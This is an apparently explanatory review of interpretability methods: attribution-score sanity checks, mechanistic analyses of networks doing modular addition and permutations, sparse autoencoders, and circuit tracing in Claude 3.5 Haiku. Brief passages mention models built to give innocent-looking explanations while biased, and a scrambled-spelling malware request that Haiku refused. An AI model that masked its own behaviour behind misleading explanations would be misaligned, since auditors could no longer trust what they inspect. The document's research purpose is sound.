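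The theorem does not apply to direct testing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can outperform more complicated attribution methods. The lender needs one extra run to find out whether a fourth card would help. It needs about 1,070 runs on a random sample to estimate what share of similar applicants would get the same decision, to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. Some questions, such as whether a set of variables guarantees a decision, still take a lot of computation to test, and attribution scores do not remove that need.

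### Randomising the network's weights

People usually view an image's attribution scores as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have higher scores. Even a convincing map, such as one that highlights the bird in a photograph, might look the same if the network had learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and comparing the new maps with the originals. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. They measured the maps' similarity in several ways, such as the correlation between their pixel rankings.

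A method that gives much the same map for a trained network and a random one can't show what the trained network has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports this problem for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM builds on it.

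*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes that conclusion because the result depends on the images. When a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, a random network's map may highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The maps highlighted the object that mattered for each task and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version of the test.

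This largely refutes the claim that guided backpropagation's maps don't depend on the network, though the maps may still be inaccurate. The randomisation test can reveal a bad method, but even a method that passes every version of it may be wrong, since a map made of arbitrary numbers calculated from the weights would also change when the weights do.

### Removing inputs and retraining

Another test is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. It should fall sharply if those pixels mattered. But a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues therefore replaced a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in every image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured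 its accuracy. They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels.

The procedure worked as intended on artificial data, where they knew which inputs were informative. When a ranking put the informative inputs last, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the inputs and started removing the informative ones.

Several teams have since applied the test to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), integrated gradients, Deep SHAP and guided backpropagation did badly, because accuracy didn't fall until the researchers had removed the 70% of pixels that these methods ranked highest. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, blurry maps from a late layer of the network, did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network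 Pruning* (2019) reached a similar result after training 120 networks (eight methods at five levels of removal, three times each). It concludes that integrated gradients can satisfy the axioms and still fail to find the pixels that matter most.

Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms because they couldn't think of a test of this kind that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network or from the side effects of altering the images. Retraining deals with some of those side effects, but as *GANMEX* points out, it measures the accuracy of new networks rather than the one whose decisions need explaining. Suppose a lender's data contain both monthly and annual income, and its network uses only monthly income. A correct method gives monthly income a high score. If we then remove monthly income and retrain, the new network will use annual income and lose no accuracy,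 so the correct method fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone.

Neighbouring pixels are also largely redundant. A cat in a photograph is still recognisable with every second pixel removed, but not when the whole cat is removed. The test may therefore favour smooth maps, which cause entire regions to be removed, over grainy ones, and there is good evidence that it does. The 2021 CIFAR-10 study found that blurring the maps from one of its own methods improved their results to match the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurriness, both in this test and in a related one. Grad-CAM's lead over integrated gradients may therefore partly reflect the blur. The poor result for integrated gradients is still a reason for caution about using the highest-scoring pixels as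 a list of what the network needs.

### When scores disagree

Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave different scores to the inputs of min(x₁, x₂) above, although neither calculation contained a mistake. A user who sees two different rankings therefore can't act on both, or assume that one of the methods is broken.

Scores can also disagree when the method stays the same and the network changes. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained on the same data, with different random seeds, to classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). All performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task for which only a few parts of the recording should matter.

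The researchers cite implementation invariance, an axiom that requires equivalent networks to get the same scores. But it applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, and two equally accurate networks may not. Their maps may differ even if each correctly describes its own network. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, so a doctor who wants to learn about hearts shouldn't rely on a map from a single network.

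Correlated inputs make the problem worse. In the example with monthly and annual income, training could have produced a network that relies on either one. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that the order of two collinear inputs is effectively a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP scores over many trained models, which would give a tie between monthly and annual income. A tie seems right for someone studying borrowers, but a refused applicant needs to know what the network that refused her relied on.

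Suppressor variables cause a similar confusion. They have no statistical relationship with the outcome but help a model interpret other inputs. Suppose a credit bureau's debt figures contain random errors, and another variable records the size of each error. The error is unrelated to who repays, but a good network will subtract it from the reported debt. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods because they assign importance to such variables. This importance correctly describes the network, since changing the recorded error changes the output, and is false only if read as a claim that errors predict default.

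### Can people find hidden shortcuts?

The practical case for attribution scores is that they help people notice when a network relies on something it shouldn't. LIME's explanations helped students see that the classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But snow is easy to see, and many of the students had suspected the classifier was using it before they saw any explanation.

A shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues concluded in a 2022 paper, which Oh and Jin cite, that post-hoc explanations may be ineffective for this purpose. A simple calculation shows one way a saliency map can fail. If one hospital treats more severe cases and its scanner makes slightly brighter images, a network could predict severe illness from the average brightness of all n pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give each pixel a score of xᵢ/n, its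 brightness divided by a constant, so the saliency map is an exact copy of the scan. A radiologist would see the bones and organs light up and might well conclude that the network was examining the patient's anatomy.

Every score in that map correctly measures how much a pixel contributed, but the radiologist needs to know which property of the pixels mattered. The electrocardiogram study describes the same problem with a map that highlights the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat. The map doesn't show whether the network responded to the bump's height, shape or timing. Someone who suspects that the scanner influenced the prediction can brighten an image and run the network again, but the radiologist's map gives no reason to suspect this.

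User studies can also measure the wrong thing. Lundberg and Lee report that SHAP agrees with human intuition better than several rival methods do. This is evidence that people find its way of dividing credit natural, which makes its scores plausible, but it doesn't show that the scores help people predict what a network will do or find its faults. Attribution methods can also be deliberately abused. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people can manipulate explanations without changing a model's outputs, and can build biased models that produce innocent-looking explanations.

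### Scores for language models

In a language model, the input variables are tokens, and the output to explain is usually the probability of one next token. Additive scores handle interactions between words poorly, and such interactions are very common in language. Suppose a model rates the phrase "not good" at −1, "good" alone at 1, and both "not" alone and an empty text at 0. If we reveal "good" first, it gets 1 and "not" gets −2. If we reveal "not" first, it gets 0 and "good" gets −1. The Shapley values average these two orders, which gives 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". A reader would conclude that "good" is irrelevant, although deleting it changes the rating from −1 to 0. Two scores that add up to −1 cannot show that one word reverses the other.

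The baseline is also less natural than a black image. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, but this doesn't normally correspond to any word, and neither do most points on the line between it and a real word's embedding. Deleting words instead may leave ungrammatical text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues avoid this problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) by training their model on text with masked tokens, so that it learns to process text with tokens missing.

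Long texts produce too many scores to read without first adding them up or selecting some of them. A 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply have a million scores, one for each pair of prompt token and reply token, not counting the influence of earlier parts of the reply on later ones. A user who wants to know whether one sentence in the prompt caused a refusal can more simply delete or rewrite the sentence and run the model again several times, since its replies may vary.

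## Small networks whose algorithm has been recovered

Attribution scores concern what a network's output depends on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how the network computes that output by examining its weights and activations. They look for patterns, propose an algorithm that would produce them, and intervene on the network to test whether it behaves as the algorithm predicts. Forcing h₁ to zero in the lender's network was a simple intervention of this kind.

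This approach has worked best on very small networks that learned an exact mathematical rule.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round, as the hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units to add modulo 113. Given two numbers a and b, the transformer produced a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers.

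The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. It became almost perfect on the unseen pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The algorithm that the team found inside the network treats numbers as points on a circle. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 360° × k/113. The network first looks up the sine and cosine of wa and wb, which are the coordinates of two points on the circle. It then adds the two angles by means of the identities

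cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1, the highest possible value, when c is the correct answer, because a full turn of the circle changes nothing.

We can work through 3 + 4 modulo 5 by hand, using k = 1 and therefore w = 72°. The number 3 sits at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 sits at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The identities give

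cosine: (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81
sine: (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

These are the coordinates of 144°, which is where 2 sits. The scores are:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

One frequency is enough for five numbers, but with 113 numbers the points are so close together that some wrong answers score almost 1. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Nanda's network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and added up their scores. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this solution as doing the same addition on several circles that turn at different speeds. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

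### Testing the account

The first clue was that the network's lookup table for numbers contained strong waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these. The formula above, with one fitted coefficient for each of the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million logits.

Nanda and colleagues then tested their explanation by intervening on the network. If they were right, the output depends on only ten directions in the activations of the hidden units, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. They measured the loss, which rises as the network gives the correct answer less probability. Removing the ten directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing. Removing everything except the ten directions halved the original loss.

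For 433 of the network's 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the unit's variation. Such formulas fitted the other 79 units less well. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Deleting parts of the network improved it. The recovered algorithm adds slightly more accurately than the network, much as TREPAN's trees corrected some of their networks' mistakes. The algorithm must therefore leave out a little of what the network computes, but this omission matters little here because the network was already almost perfect.

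The algorithm also helps explain grokking. The team measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, the circle algorithm gradually formed while performance on new pairs stayed poor. That performance suddenly improved when the network lost what it had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It also notes that the measures typically come from analysing the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't use theirs to predict when grokking would happen.

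Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a similar but simpler network and traces its choice of frequencies to the random starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a theory of the order in which frequencies appear. In its example, the network learns them one at a time, starting with those strongest in the encoding of the numbers.

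### A second algorithm for the same task

A small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. They also trained a version whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. This network still placed the numbers on circles but could not use attention to do the multiplication that the clock requires.

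Instead, the network used the midpoint between the two points, a method the team calls the pizza algorithm. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 252°. Doubling that angle gives 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the position of 2. The other pairs that add up to 2 are 0 and 2, and 1 and 1. Their midpoints lie at 72°, directly opposite 252°, and doubling 72° also gives 144°. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for hidden units to compute because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

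The midpoint is close to the centre when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which makes the line hard to identify. The score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, this score is 0.81 for 3 + 4 but 0.31 for 0 + 2, while the clock gives 1 in both cases. We can therefore tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether the scores depend on the distance between the inputs.

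When the team isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula explained 75%. So the wrong algorithm can explain most of the variation in a network's output. Interventions don't necessarily distinguish the two algorithms either. Both rely on the key frequencies, so deleting those should cripple a pizza network just as it crippled Nanda's. The better evidence that Nanda's network is a clock is that its hidden units closely match the clock's identities, which explain over 90% of the variation in each of the ten directions.

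Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention and the width of the network. Strong attention favoured the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock. The networks answered perfectly with either algorithm, so a user could not have told from the answers which one a network was using.

Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% placed the numbers on circles. With two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. The criterion was strict, so some of the others may have come close to meeting it. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the team left those networks' algorithms for future study.

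### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

Modular addition forms a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as two given ones combined.

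They proposed a generalisation of the clock. Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. Rotations of a circle are a simple case. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for both inputs and multiplies them. For each possible answer, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and adds up the diagonal entries. With permutation matrices for five objects, this sum counts the objects that end up where they started. The correct answer scores 5, and an answer that differs from it by swapping two objects scores 3. The network mainly used a more compact representation, which subtracts one from each count.

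The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two representations explained 85% of the variation in the logits, and deleting the matrix product for the main one raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. Networks trained on seven different groups had the same kind of structure, although networks with different random seeds often used different representations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks in the same way and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They proposed instead that hidden units respond to where individual objects end up.

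Suppose a unit checks whether object 1 ends up in place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place m, and the second fills place 5 with whatever is in some place n. Object 1 reaches place 5 exactly when m = n. The unit can therefore assign the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtract the number for n from the number for m. The result is zero only if m = n. Because hidden units replace negative sums with zero, it takes a second unit with the signs reversed to catch every mismatch. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of object and place, are more than enough to identify a rearrangement. (All rearrangements that send object 1 to the same place form what mathematicians call a coset.)

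The two accounts are hard to distinguish by their outputs. The matrix calculation counts the objects that a possible answer puts in the right place, so a network that adds up the checks will produce similar logits.

Stander and colleagues therefore tested their account by intervention. If the network relies on two numbers cancelling, reversing both signs should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin its accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. They also replaced the hidden units' cut-off at zero with an absolute value, which should make the checks cleaner. The loss fell, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict. Even so, they concluded that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

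Their caution was justified. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that both accounts correctly describe individual hidden units but don't fully explain how the units work together. The matrix account doesn't explain how the units carry out the multiplication, and the coset account doesn't determine which numbers the network assigns to the places. Many choices of numbers would cancel in the right cases, but a bad choice could also nearly cancel in wrong ones.

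In their own account, the numbers come from a symmetrical set of points. For the main representation, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the objects rearranges the points. The network projects the points onto a line to get its numbers and needs one hidden unit for every pair of points, 25 in all. Another representation of the same dimension needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 units. This explains why Chughtai's networks learned it less often, which had been a puzzle.

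Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network to which the coset account cannot apply, and the results went in the same direction. Stander's results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have refuted it.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter test. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. They write a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. The bound must hold even if the explanation behind the program is wrong. They score the explanation by how much computation the program needs, which measures the proof's length, and by how close the bound comes to the true accuracy.

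One study examined 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These networks pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so even a single 10 among three 9s gets about 53% of the total.

Running all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof. The explanation allows shortcuts. Since the order of the numbers has almost no effect, for example, the program can consider only sequences with at most three different numbers and allow for the worst possible effect of order. On average, the results were:

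| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and allow for the worst order | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking combinations of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof gives up less than five percentage points of accuracy and needs about four million times less computation. The shorter proof is much looser because the networks don't follow the explanation exactly. Their weights contain small deviations with no apparent pattern, and a valid proof has to assume that these combine in the most harmful way. A hundred random errors of 0.01 would typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of errors a key obstacle, and it gets worse as more components feed into one another.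 The bound also depends on how carefully the errors are estimated. When the team replaced the attention scores with a simple approximation, a careful estimate of the resulting error gave a bound of 67.5%, while a cruder one gave 28.4%.

Wu and colleagues used this method to compare the accounts of the permutation networks. They trained 100 networks, all of which had the properties that the matrix and coset accounts describe. But the coset account never gave a lower bound on accuracy above zero, and the team couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account either. Their own account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs.

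For about half of the networks, their bound was also zero. When they examined these networks, they found that many departed from the account in ways the earlier evidence had not shown. Some, for instance, lacked necessary pairs of points. They suspect that such networks replace an exact sum with an approximation, as Yip and colleagues had found in networks for modular addition.

As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a bound of zero doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because someone might find a better way to turn the explanation into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. But like Kolmogorov complexity, compact proofs measure simplicity for a computer rather than for a person.

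### What these networks have in common

All of these tasks have a short, exact rule that the researchers knew in advance. The training data contain no errors, and the networks are small enough to run on every possible input. Mathematicians had already worked out the relevant theory, so the researchers could recognise a sine wave or a coset. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for a one-layer network. Nobody knows an exact rule for who repays a loan, and the lender has none of the other advantages except perhaps a small network.

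Knowing the rule a network follows doesn't reveal the algorithm it uses. Nanda's network added numbers modulo 113 by a method quite different from the obvious one, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. The researchers had to study the network's weights to identify the method.

Recent work has found the same structure in other settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a hidden unit in a model trained on multi-step arithmetic matches the theoretical pattern for modular addition almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a network that takes pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum. The network's attention layer supplies the separate sines and cosines, and the next layer contains their products. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites evidence of similar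 waves in large language models doing arithmetic. These findings suggest that networks that add commonly use the circle, but in each case the researchers already knew what to look for. For most of what a language model does, there is no known formula to compare with its activations.

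## Features and circuits in large language models

Researchers who study a language model have no known formula to look for, so they have to work out what the model represents from its activations. They began with single hidden units, often called neurons. Some neurons in image networks have a clear meaning, such as "wheel" or "car". Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found a few neurons like that in language models, but that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

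### Why one neuron has many meanings

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in the activations instead of a single neuron.

For example, two activations can represent three features if the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. A feature's measured value is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in the feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, it measures 1 and the other two measure −0.5, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative values. If the first two are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and each of these features measures only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together, and most concepts in a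 text are rare. But the first activation changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning.

Larger networks have room for many more features. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 activations per token at each layer. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Features stored along such directions barely interfere with each other, so the model could hold far more than 2,304 of them.

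### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations x, turns it into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from z:

z = max(0, Ex + b)
x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each position in z stands for one candidate feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training minimises on average over many tokens:

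‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large values in z, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In the example with three features, suppose only the second is present. An autoencoder that has learned its direction can rebuild the activations with a single value of 1. One that has learned only horizontal and vertical directions needs values of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the true directions, provided that all directions have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink z and enlarge D. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest values of z. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma with 73,728 candidate features, typically allowing about 160 to be active at once.

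The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million is at most about 3% of them.

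### A replacement model

A list of features doesn't show how the model computes one feature from another. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers then process each token separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token, and adds its output to that list. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature is hard to follow through an MLP layer because it is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own cut-off. To get around this, they explored transcoders, which learn to produce an MLP layer's output from its input using a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers can then trace the connections between those units instead of between the original neurons.

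Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Its features read from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the output of the original MLP there, then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a₁ + D_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

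Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over the layers and the second over all the features, and dᵢ contains all the output weights of feature i. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

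Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, a surrogate that has to copy the original at each layer and not just at the output. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The team tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. Small errors at one layer also grow as they pass through later layers.

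A copy that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this corrected copy, called the local replacement model, adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and keeps the original model's attention patterns for that prompt. Its output then equals the original's exactly. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the corrections would produce it even with a useless transcoder.

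The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the correction terms (error nodes) and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It then contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total is 3, and "say Austin" becomes active if its threshold is below 3.

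A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the team removes the nodes that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then read the remaining graph and group similar features by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state and then its capital.

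In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups promote "say Austin". Direct arrows also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When the team suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The team then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California" instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

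This last result is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, because a memorised sentence about Dallas wouldn't yield the capital of California. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects. But the interventions were blunt, since the team pushed whole groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. They also usually tried several layers and chose the one with the largest effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the order of the steps than for the strength of any single arrow.

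Haiku also adds numbers, so it can be compared with the small networks that add on a circle. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit, using features that act like entries in an addition table ("a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9"). The paths meet near the end, and the researchers describe the whole as a set of heuristics, not a single coherent procedure. Other researchers had found evidence of the clock algorithm in language models' representations of numbers, and Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts broadly compatible.

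The researchers misinterpreted features even for addition, where they could check every possible input. Judging by the surrounding text, they took the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". They suspect that such errors are much worse for features related to refusing requests, where nobody can check every input.

### What the graphs leave out

The error nodes show how much the transcoder missed. In one sample graph from the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. The other 39% began at error nodes, which the graph does not explain. With transcoders that each cover a single layer, only 37% could be traced back to the same prompt.

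The method can also fail entirely on some prompts. When the team used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs don't explain attention either, because they take the attention patterns as given. Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and it picked option B, 1945. The graph shows that the answer came from the "B" in the question, but not why the model attended to B instead of A or C, which is what needs explaining. The graphs also leave out inactive features, though their inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model invents a fact about a familiar name, a researcher has to notice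 that these features are off.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement and is hard to check. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since collaborated on Neuronpedia to replicate and extend the method.

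The steps that the graphs do include may also be wrong. A transcoder can produce the right outputs by the wrong steps, and its training can encourage this. Suppose a model goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" in one layer and from "Texas" to "southern state" in a later one. A cross-layer feature for "Dallas" can write both results directly, which uses one fewer feature and so lowers the sparsity penalty. The outputs would be correct, but the graph would not show that "southern state" depends on "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case. With single-layer transcoders, the graph for a prompt about Copenhagen showed a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into features of the first layer.

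They measured the problem by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did better at ranking features by influence, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model.

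### Autoencoders with random parts

All of this assumes that the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, made by mixing 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, which keeps a fixed number of values per input, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

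The team then trained autoencoders on Gemma while holding some parts at random values. In one version, the feature directions stayed random and only the rest of the autoencoder learned. In another, the encoder weights, which largely determine when a feature is active, stayed random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points. If the standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has found real features, these versions should do badly. For one common type of autoencoder, the results were:

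| Version | Variation explained | Identifying a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 in the middle test. In the editing test, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French. The team also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which passages would activate that feature. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

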